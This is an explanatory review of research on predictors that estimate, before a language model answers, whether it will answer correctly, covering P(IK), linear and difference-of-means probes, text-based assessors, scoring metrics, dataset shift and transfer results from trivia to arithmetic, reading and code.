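# Do predictors of whether a language model knows an answer transfer across tasks and domains?

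## What these predictors are and how they are scored

A correctness predictor is a trained classifier that estimates, from a question alone and before any answer exists, how likely a particular language model is to answer correctly. Almost any large language model can name the first president of the United States, but some cannot name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 (Idaho). A good predictor for one of those models would give the first question a high score and the second a low one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained such a predictor at the AI company Anthropic and called its output P(IK), for "probability that I know". For a model with 52 billion parameters, P(IK) on the rodeo question was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%.

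An early score lets a system act before it generates a long and possibly wrong reply. If the score predicts failure, the system can search for the fact, hand the question to a stronger model or decline to answer.

Here, "know" means "answer correctly", which researchers define in different ways. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, count a question as known if the model gets it right when it picks the most probable next word at every step. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also tried more generous rules, such as counting a success if any of five attempts is correct. None of these is quite knowledge in the everyday sense, because a model can be right by chance. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans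 with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where a model that guesses at random will be right about three times in four.

### From question to hidden states to text

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step as a sum:

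h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l. It equals the hidden state from the layer below plus two terms, a and f. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and f comes from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next.

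In these models, a token cannot attend to the tokens after it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position in the input therefore has access to the whole input. This is why so many correctness predictors start from the hidden state at or near the end of the question. A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. An assessor predicts a model's success without using that model's hidden states, working instead from the question text or from an outside model's numerical summary of it.

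Judging an answer that the model has already written is a separate task. Chen and colleagues write U(x) for the uncertainty of a question x, and U(x, y) for the uncertainty of that question with a particular answer y, which can also take the answer into account. A score computed before the model answers is the same for every answer it might give, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) attributes the weaker results of its own pre-answer estimates to this limit. If a model gets a question right on six attempts out of ten, the best possible pre-answer score is 0.6, which doesn't identify the four wrong attempts. But pre-answer estimates were much faster in the same experiments, taking 25 to 44 milliseconds, while post-answer estimates took tens to hundreds of seconds, nearly all of it spent writing the answer.

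### The questions

Five datasets come up again and again in this literature.

- TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues introduced in *TriviaQA* (2017), asks general-knowledge questions that trivia enthusiasts wrote, about 95,000 in all.
- LAMBADA asks for the missing last word of a story passage; Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, chose passages where people need the whole text to guess it.
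- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sets 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH sets 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) grades from 1 to 5 for difficulty.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems, and the makers of *LiveCodeBench* (2024) keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have met them in training.

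### AUROC, Brier score and calibration

Suppose a model answers three of five questions correctly. The table shows its results and three sets of predictions, all invented for illustration. The first set comes from a fairly good predictor, the second divides each of those scores by ten, and the third gives every question a score of 0.6.

| Question | Model's answer | Original scores | Divided by ten | Constant |
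|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | right | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | right | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Birth year of a minor politician | wrong | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Country of a small town | right | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| State of a rodeo hall of fame | wrong | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| **Average score** (true rate 0.60) | | 0.58 | 0.058 | 0.60 |

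AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly answered question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrongly answered one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The original scores rank five of them correctly. The exception is the pair in which the small town, answered correctly, scores 0.4 and the politician, answered wrongly, scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the constant predictor gets exactly 0.5. Pairs can also mix topics, so a predictor may rank many of them correctly just by giving questions about capital cities higher scores than questions about rodeo.

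The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the original scores, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.162. Lower is better, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Among questions scored near 0.8, for example, the model should answer about 80% correctly. The usual check sorts predictions into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct answers. In the table, the top two questions average 0.85, and the model answered both correctly. The bottom three average 0.40, and it answered one correctly, a share of 0.33. Five questions are far too few to draw conclusions from these gaps. Kadavath and colleagues used ten equal groups. Papers report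 the average gap across groups as expected calibration error.

Dividing the predictions by ten preserves their order, so the AUROC does not change. But the probabilities are now far too low. They imply that the model will fail on almost every question, and their Brier score is twice as bad as that of always predicting 0.5. The constant predictor has the opposite fault. Its average matches the true rate exactly, but it gives every question the same probability, so it is useless for deciding which question to look up.

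When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and applied it to arithmetic, its ranking carried over better than its probabilities. Its AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864), but its Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.151). Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data lowered the Brier score on arithmetic to 0.042 and raised the AUROC, which had little room to improve, to 0.987.

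Many later papers report only AUROC, and some of their predictors do not produce probabilities. The probe in *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) outputs a position along a line, with no points that correspond to probabilities of 0 and 1. This is enough to compute AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ordered, but a system that must decide whether a 30% risk of error justifies a search needs a probability.

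The Brier score makes predictors look better than they are on very hard tasks. If a model gets one question in twenty right, a predictor that always outputs zero has a Brier score of 0.05, even though it gives no information about individual questions. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar warning about their GSM8K figures, because their model failed most of those problems.

AUROC can also measure how much a predictor gains by waiting for the answer. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt and another on the hidden state at the end of the answer, using a Qwen 3.5 model with four billion parameters. On MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, the early probe reached an AUROC of 0.63 and the late one 0.83. On BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks, they reached 0.81 and 0.92. An AUROC of 0.63 before the answer may therefore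 be low partly because the question reveals little about whether the model will get it right, and not only because the predictor is badly made.

### What can change between training and use

Transfer means a predictor's performance on a task or domain absent from its training data. New questions can differ from the training questions in three ways, and each reduces performance differently.

The kind of question can change while everything else stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a predictor trained on assorted trivia might then be applied to thousands of questions of the form "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", one of the sets that Cencerrado and colleagues built. If the signs of success are the same for towns as for trivia, the predictor can still work, though it may have been trained on few examples like these and its estimates may be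 rough.

The base rate, the share of questions the model gets right, can also change. The Qwen model that Alkiek and colleagues tested answered 82% of BBH questions correctly without extended reasoning, but only 64% of MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) studies the case where only the proportions of the two classes change, while the cases within each class look the same as before. In a pandemic, for example, the same cough is more likely to be a sign of the disease because more people have it.

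If only the base rate changes and the new rate is known, the scores are easy to correct with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes for classifiers in general. The correction converts a score to odds, multiplies by the new base-rate odds, divides by the old ones, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, if a predictor is trained where the model gets 60% right (odds of 1.5) and used where it gets 20% right (odds of 0.25), the correction divides all odds by six, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.6 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The questions stay in the same order. A change in the base rate alone can therefore ruin calibration but does not change the expected AUROC, so a real fall in AUROC must have another cause.

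The last possibility is concept shift, in which the relation between the predictor's inputs and success changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. For a correctness predictor, the equivalent would be a pattern in the hidden states that accompanies the recall of a fact and could predict success very well on trivia but not at all on a six-step word problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning system, because nothing in the old data shows how the relation will change.

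A move from trivia to programming probably involves all three at once. Training a fresh predictor on the new task helps to separate them. If it does well where the old one failed, the hidden states did hold usable information about success, and the old predictor had learned the wrong pattern for the new task. If the fresh one fails too, the hidden states may have held little of that information before the model started writing.

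### Knowledge or topic

A high AUROC does not show what the predictor has learned. It may track knowledge, by detecting a difference in the model's hidden states that depends on whether this model can produce this answer. Or it may have learned which topics and formats the model usually handles well. For example, models tend to do well on questions about capital cities but not on questions about regional sports halls, and a predictor could learn this from the questions alone, without the hidden states. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their own predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general.

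*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) treats a hidden state as a combination of two parts, h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private. The public part holds question-side information that any model could extract, such as the question's domain and the types of things it names. The private part holds model-side information that is specific to the model, such as whether it retrieved a fact from memory.

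Even crude question-side information can help. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. How much this information helps also varies with the task. Alkiek and colleagues trained a classifier on the question text alone and got an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, compared with 0.81 for their early probe. On MedQA, the text classifier got 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.63 for the probe. They conclude that difficulty on BBH is visible in the question, whereas difficulty on medical questions depends on whether the model knows the fact.

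Transfer matters to this dispute because the two readings imply different results. A predictor that has only learned which trivia topics the model handles well should be of little use on new topics. Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA and found that it beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on the towns and by 10 to 22 on the birth years of notable people. On TriviaQA, an assessor working from the question text had been slightly ahead of the probe. These results favour the knowledge reading, at least for facts. The same probe was close to chance on GSM8K, so it had not learned to predict the model's success in general.

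A predictor can succeed in a new domain without detecting whether the model knows the answer. For example, it could learn only that the model tends to answer questions about well-known subjects correctly, and that would transfer from trivia to towns to politicians. The result for the rodeo question is similarly ambiguous. P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the article was added, which may show that the hidden states register that the answer is now available, or only that an article on the right subject precedes the question. The best argument against the simpler second explanation is that Kadavath and colleagues had trained the predictor only on questions without articles, so it could not have learned that the model tends to answer correctly when an article is attached.

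## How a correctness predictor is built

To build a correctness predictor, researchers ask one language model thousands of questions, grade its answers and use the grades as training targets. They then choose the predictor's input, such as a hidden state or the text of the question, and train the predictor to match the targets.

### Asking the questions

The record needs many correct and many incorrect answers. Cencerrado and colleagues therefore chose datasets on which their models did neither very well nor very badly, and avoided multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right. They put three worked examples before each question so the model would follow the expected format. Kadavath and colleagues used ten examples for trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, and none for Python functions.

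The researchers must also decide how the model picks each token from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle repeating a question gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature setting evens out or sharpens those probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

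### Grading the answers

The grader that takes the least compute compares the model's answer with a reference answer as strings, as Kadavath and colleagues did for TriviaQA. A strict comparison would mark "JFK" wrong if the reference were "John F. Kennedy". The ten worked examples reduce such errors by showing the model what form the answer should take, but some will remain.

Many researchers use a looser measure called ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference, then combines the sequence's share of each text into a score between 0 and 1. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) follows earlier work in using 0.3 as the pass mark. If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference is "George Eliot", the answer "George Orwell" shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and passes. A correct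 answer of 17 words that ends in "George Eliot" scores 0.21 and fails.

Using another language model as the judge works better. In *The Illusion of Progress*, people graded 200 answers, and their agreement with ROUGE-L was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary data. But judges also make errors that depend on their instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that a judge instructed to check whether an answer is faithful to a short reference may penalise true statements that the reference leaves out.

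How much grading errors matter depends on which answers the grader gets wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that are unrelated to a predictor's scores from errors that are correlated with them. Unrelated errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but favour no method over another. For example, if a model gets half the questions right and the grader flips 10% of the grades at random, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.74.

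Related errors in the grader and the predictor can bias the result either way. Santilli and colleagues show this with methods that score an answer after the model has written it. If both the grader and the method give long answers lower scores, the method looks better than it is. A predictor that sees only the question could benefit in a similar way. If string matching often marks correct answers wrong on questions about people with several names, the predictor could learn to give those questions low scores. Its accuracy would then look better on a test set labelled by the same grader, but what it learned would not help on another dataset with a different grader.

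Researchers must also decide how to label responses in which the model says it does not know. Cencerrado and colleagues count them as wrong answers, which makes sense if the aim is to predict correct answers. *CHORD* (2026), which aims to detect false statements, puts them in the same class as correct answers. A predictor should therefore give questions that the model declines to answer low scores if trained on the first kind of label and high scores if trained on the second.

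Code and mathematics are easier to grade, but the grades can still be wrong. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses unit tests, which run the program and check its output. Kadavath and colleagues also used unit tests, on functions from GitHub, but they included any function whose tests ran at least half its lines, so some faulty programs could pass. On GSM8K they checked only the final number, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning.

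### From grades to labels

Kadavath and colleagues drew their 30 samples per question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training data. They trained with cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the true label a low probability. For a predicted probability p, the total penalty on this question is

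−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 20/30. The copies therefore have the same effect as a single question with a target of 0.67.

This target is only an estimate of the model's true success rate. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error is about 0.09 with 30 samples and 0.22 with five. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew 50 samples per problem from their smaller models but only five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, because sampling from it took more compute.

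Cencerrado and colleagues took one greedy answer per question and labelled it 1 or 0. This takes much less compute, but it measures something different. Suppose a model names the right author 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong ones. Its success rate is 0.4, but its greedy answer will probably be right, and so will a majority vote over many samples. If the whole 60% goes to one wrong author instead, the success rate is still 0.4, but the greedy answer and the vote will probably both be wrong. If the model only has to be right at least once in five samples, it succeeds 92% of the time in both cases.

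Even with sampled answers, researchers usually need a yes-or-no label to compute AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half the samples were correct, which meant at least 16 out of 30. On GSM8K, where few problems met this threshold, they sometimes lowered it to a quarter.

The labels also count lucky guesses as correct. On Owain Evans's composite-number question, random guessing would give a target of about 0.74, the same as for a fact that the model recalls about three times in four. Drawing more samples would not change this. A predictor could learn from the question's wording alone that many answers would be correct, and so score well on such questions without detecting whether the model knows anything.

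A label can also reflect the model's accuracy on a type of question rather than on the individual question. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic questions, and labeled each answer with GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplication questions wrong. Such labels teach the model how often it is right on each type of question, but not which questions within a type it will get right.

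### Fitting the predictor

#### A value head

Kadavath and colleagues added a value head to the model, a small extra output that produces one number, z, at each token. The usual formula for turning such a number into a probability is

P(IK) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 2 gives 0.88. They trained the head only at the last token of the input and read the score there at test time. Because a new head gives meaningless scores at first, they fine-tuned it together with the whole model, at a third of the original learning rate. They also used unusually large batches of 7,680 examples, to average out the noise in the labels.

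A fine-tuned predictor is an altered copy of the model that wrote the answers. Fine-tuning can create features that help predict correctness, so a high score is weaker evidence about what the original hidden states contained than a high score from a probe would be.

#### A linear probe

A linear probe leaves the model unchanged. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, the model processes each of 444 programming problems once, and the probe takes 2,560 numbers from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The method rescales each number to a common mean and spread. Principal component analysis then replaces the numbers with a smaller set of combinations that keeps 95% of the variation. Logistic regression gives each combination a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum to a probability with the formula above.

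When there are more numbers than problems, a classifier can fit the training data perfectly by chance. Using fewer numbers or penalizing large weights makes this less likely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reduces 2,048 numbers to 16 combinations. Both papers compute the rescaling and the combinations from the training questions alone, so that no information about the test questions leaks into the predictor.

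Lugoloobi and colleagues used logistic regression for yes-or-no labels and ridge regression for success rates. Ridge regression predicts a quantity and penalises large weights. They calibrated the yes-or-no probes by fitting a curve on held-out questions to turn the raw scores into better probabilities.

#### The difference of means

The probe of Cencerrado and colleagues is simpler still. They averaged the hidden states of the questions that the model answered correctly, averaged those of the questions that it answered incorrectly, and subtracted:

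w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

The vector w points from the average failure to the average success. If m is the point halfway between the two averages, the score of a new hidden state h is

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score measures how far h lies from the midpoint in the direction of success.

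Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the hidden states average (5, 4) for questions the model answered correctly and (2, 0) for those it answered incorrectly. Then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (3.5, 2). A new question at (6, 3) differs from the midpoint by (2.5, 1), so its score is (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.3. A question at (3, 1) scores −1.1, so the predictor ranks it lower.

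Building a predictor from average hidden states takes little data. Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. But the formula ignores how much the hidden states vary around each average, so a direction that varies widely for unrelated reasons can add noise to the score. Logistic regression can learn to give such a direction less weight.

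#### An assessor

For their assessors, Cencerrado and colleagues used a separate OpenAI model to turn each question into an embedding, a vector of 3,072 numbers that represents the question's meaning. They then trained a classifier to predict the target model's grades from these embeddings. The classifier is specific to the target model because it is trained on that model's grades, but its input would be the same for any target model.

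Lugoloobi and colleagues built two simpler kinds of assessor. One uses the words in the question, giving more weight to rare words, and the other uses only the number of words. Their performance shows how much of a probe's success simple features of the text could explain.

#### Confidence in words

A model can also learn to state its chance of success in its output. Kadavath and colleagues trained their model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped that worked examples from a new task would improve its estimates on that task, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they chose the value head instead.

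Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general way to train a model to state, before it answers, the probability that it will be correct. Training compares this probability with the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to the true probability. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a model with a 0.6 chance of being correct gets an expected penalty of 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to the tokens a model uses to express its confidence, though there the model gives its confidence together with the answer, not before it.

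Without training, a model's stated confidence can be useless. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with three to nine billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Cencerrado and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for its confidence on TriviaQA questions and got an AUROC of 0.502, about the same as guessing.

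### Choosing a layer and a position

A probe can read any layer of the model. To choose one, Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tried every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones. Early layers did poorly, and results levelled off around the middle. The best was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The builder also chooses the token position at which the probe reads the hidden state. Chat models place a few fixed tokens after the question to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply, and a probe can read any of these positions. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every combination of layer and position across these tokens and found that the position affected their results.

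Trying many combinations and reporting the best test score makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose 20 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.60, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.03. If those errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.66 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions and test them on another. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this with nested cross-validation. It holds out a fifth of the problems, chooses the layer and the penalty using only the rest, and tests that choice once on the held-out fifth. It repeats this process with 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. The choice of layer made little difference because the layers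 tested, 29 to 36, performed almost equally well.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also chose the layer on held-out questions and tested once, and some of their scores fell sharply on the test. For GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting, the GSM8K probe fell from 0.921 to 0.629. Each set had more than a thousand questions, so a lucky choice of layer seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. At the high setting, the probe for AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, fell from 0.761 to 0.286, but that test had only 30 problems. The model solves about 96% of AIME problems, so the test score probably depends on one or two failures.

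In a transfer experiment, the layer should be chosen without using the new task. Cencerrado and colleagues found that, for the larger Llama, the layer they had chosen on trivia gave an AUROC of 0.499 on GSM8K, while the best layer for GSM8K gave 0.625. GSM8K is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and some layers may well transfer better than others. But finding the better layer requires graded answers from the new task, and a predictor trained only on trivia is built without them.

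### Choices that could affect transfer

Differences in prompt format are easy to overlook. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, each trivia question followed ten other trivia questions with their answers, while each Python task came at the end of a partly written file. When a predictor trained on one task is applied to the other, both the format and the subject change, and either change could affect its scores.

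A more flexible classifier can also learn patterns that hold only in the training data. Cencerrado and colleagues built assessors with both logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which can combine features in more complicated ways. For all six models, the trees did better than logistic regression on TriviaQA but worse on the birth years of notable people. For Llama 3.1 8B, switching to trees raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.896 on TriviaQA and lowered it from 0.630 to 0.560 on birth years.

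A system that acts on the scores also needs a cut-off between likely successes and likely failures, and the cut-off may transfer badly even when the ranking transfers well. For Mistral's Ministral 8B, the direction that Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.840 on questions about which country a town is in. With a cut-off also set on trivia, it classified only 50% of those questions correctly, compared with 77% when they used the town questions to set both the direction and the cut-off.

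## From trivia to arithmetic, reading and code

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) trained correctness predictors on trivia alone, then tested them on very different tasks. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned each of Anthropic's own models together with its value head. Cencerrado and colleagues left six open models unchanged and took a single direction from each model's hidden states. In both experiments, the predictors were good at ranking simple arithmetic questions by how likely the model was to answer correctly, but poor at ranking multi-step word problems.

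### P(IK) on unfamiliar tasks

The table shows how P(IK) performed for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model after training on TriviaQA only.

| Test task | What the model had to do | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | answer a general-knowledge question | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Arithmetic | work out a sum, difference or product | 0.928 | 0.194 |
| Python functions | complete a function so that it passes its tests | 0.687 | 0.164 |
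| GSM8K | solve a word problem, with written reasoning | 0.624 | 0.200 |
| LAMBADA | supply the missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 |

The predictor ranked questions better on arithmetic, a task it was not trained on, than on trivia. The make-up of the arithmetic test set probably explains much of this. It mixes 19 types of question, from "What is 4 plus 9?" to "What is 423 times 740?", which differ greatly in difficulty. A predictor could rank most pairs correctly by giving lower scores to longer numbers and to multiplication, without detecting whether the model would get a particular product right. Suppose the model got half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 5% of the time. Scoring questions only by which half they came from would give an AUROC of 0.95. Kadavath and colleagues report one AUROC for the whole mixture, so the 0.928 could come largely from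 differences between types.

Even so, the predictor was not trained on any graded arithmetic, so its scores must reflect something that trivia and arithmetic share. This may be familiarity. Internet text contains "4 plus 9" many times and "423 times 740" hardly ever, just as it mentions some people far more than others.

The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking because they were mostly too low. That raises the Brier score without changing the order of the questions, so a few graded arithmetic questions could be enough to correct the probabilities.

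The predictor failed worse on LAMBADA, where it gave low scores to nearly all the passages. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. If every score had been 0.2, a Brier score of 0.431 would mean that the model could complete about 65% of the passages. Raising all the scores would correct their average but not the ranking of the passages, which was also weak. The hidden states do contain the information needed for a better ranking, since a predictor trained on all the tasks except GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.853 on LAMBADA.

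Kadavath and colleagues do not explain why the scores were so low. One possible reason is that LAMBADA prompts look very different from trivia questions. The model has to fill in a missing word in a piece of fiction, often a character's name. In one of their examples, a telephone operator says that he has Gloria on the line, and the missing word is "Gloria". A predictor that had learned to give low scores to questions about obscure people might also give this prompt a low score, although the answer is in the passage.

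Across four model sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the AUROC of trivia-trained P(IK) on arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA generally rose with size. Calibration also tended to improve, except on LAMBADA. This could mean that larger models represent their chances of success in a more general way. But models of different sizes also answer different questions correctly, so each predictor had to separate the questions differently. For example, a small model might fail at nearly all multiplication, while a large one might fail only at long multiplication.

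### When the prompt contains the answer

A second set of tests kept the question the same and changed the text before or after it. The rise in P(IK) from 18% to 78% on the rodeo question was part of a wider pattern. Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK) on TriviaQA questions with and without the accompanying Wikipedia article placed first, cutting long articles to fit the model's context. On average the articles raised P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the relevant fact is easier to find in a short text.

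This is hard to reconcile with the LAMBADA result, where the scores stayed low even though the answer can also be in the text. The format may explain the difference, because the prompt with an article attached still ended in a trivia question, the kind of input the predictor was trained on.

The researchers then added hints to GSM8K problems. In one problem, four pupils collect points towards a class trip. The full hint works out each pupil's total, adds them up and gives the number of points still missing, so the model only has to copy the answer. The researchers also cut hints off partway, so that the model had to finish the solution itself. P(IK) generally rose as the hint got longer, although neither of the two predictors was trained on GSM8K. The rise was less consistent for the predictor trained on trivia than for the one trained on several tasks.

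An increase like this could simply be a response to extra text that looks like mathematics. To test for that, the researchers gave the predictor trained on several tasks two kinds of unhelpful hint:

- **Incorrect hints** came from the model's own attempts at the same problem, which they chose because they ended in a wrong answer.
- **Irrelevant hints** were worked solutions to other problems.

Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK), so the predictor was not just responding to the presence of a worked solution. Incorrect hints produced lower scores than correct ones, but the researchers note that incorrect hints still partly fooled the predictor. This is a serious weakness for any system that uses P(IK) to decide whether retrieved material is good enough, because a document on the right subject with the wrong answer resembles an incorrect hint more than an irrelevant one.

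### One direction in six open models

Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. Three consist of factual questions: which country a town is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The fourth consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with two numbers, and the fifth is GSM8K. The table compares the AUROC of the probe, the logistic-regression assessor and each model's stated confidence.

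| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Birth years | Towns | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| | Assessor | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| | Stated | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| | Assessor | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
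| | Stated | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| | Assessor | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.400 | 0.584 |
| | Stated | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.758 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Probe | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| | Assessor | 0.790 | 0.709 | 0.663 | 0.601 | 0.337 | 0.576 |
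| | Stated | 0.619 | 0.605 | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.499 | 0.503 |
| Mistral 7B | Probe | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| | Assessor | 0.846 | 0.673 | 0.710 | 0.638 | 0.493 | 0.559 |
| | Stated | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.525 |
| Ministral 8B | Probe | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| | Assessor | 0.789 | 0.623 | 0.682 | 0.626 | 0.454 | 0.598 |
| | Stated | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.577 |

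On TriviaQA itself, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models, and the more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, beat it for all six. So for trivia, the text of a question was enough to predict success at least as well as this probe did.

The order reversed outside trivia, where the probe did better than both alternatives for every model on birth years and towns. Its lead over the better of the two was 6 to 12 points of AUROC on birth years and 7 to 22 on towns. (The paper's text gives ranges of 10 to 22 and 5 to 18, which do not match its table.) On Olympic medals, the probe's lead shrank to between 1 and 11 points for five models, and the assessor did best for Qwen.

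The assessors did especially badly on arithmetic, where five of the six scored below 0.5. The DeepSeek model's assessor scored 0.337, meaning it rated the wrongly answered question higher in about two pairs out of three. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the assessors had learned accidental features of trivia questions, while the probes had picked up a real signal of competence inside the model. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second needs more care. An assessor trained on trivia can fail on arithmetic even if the text of an arithmetic question is informative. "531 times 955" is visibly harder than "5 plus 2", and an assessor trained on graded arithmetic could easily learn this. The hidden states may contain a general sign of difficulty or familiarity that works across subjects, which would help the probe without indicating whether the model can produce a particular answer.

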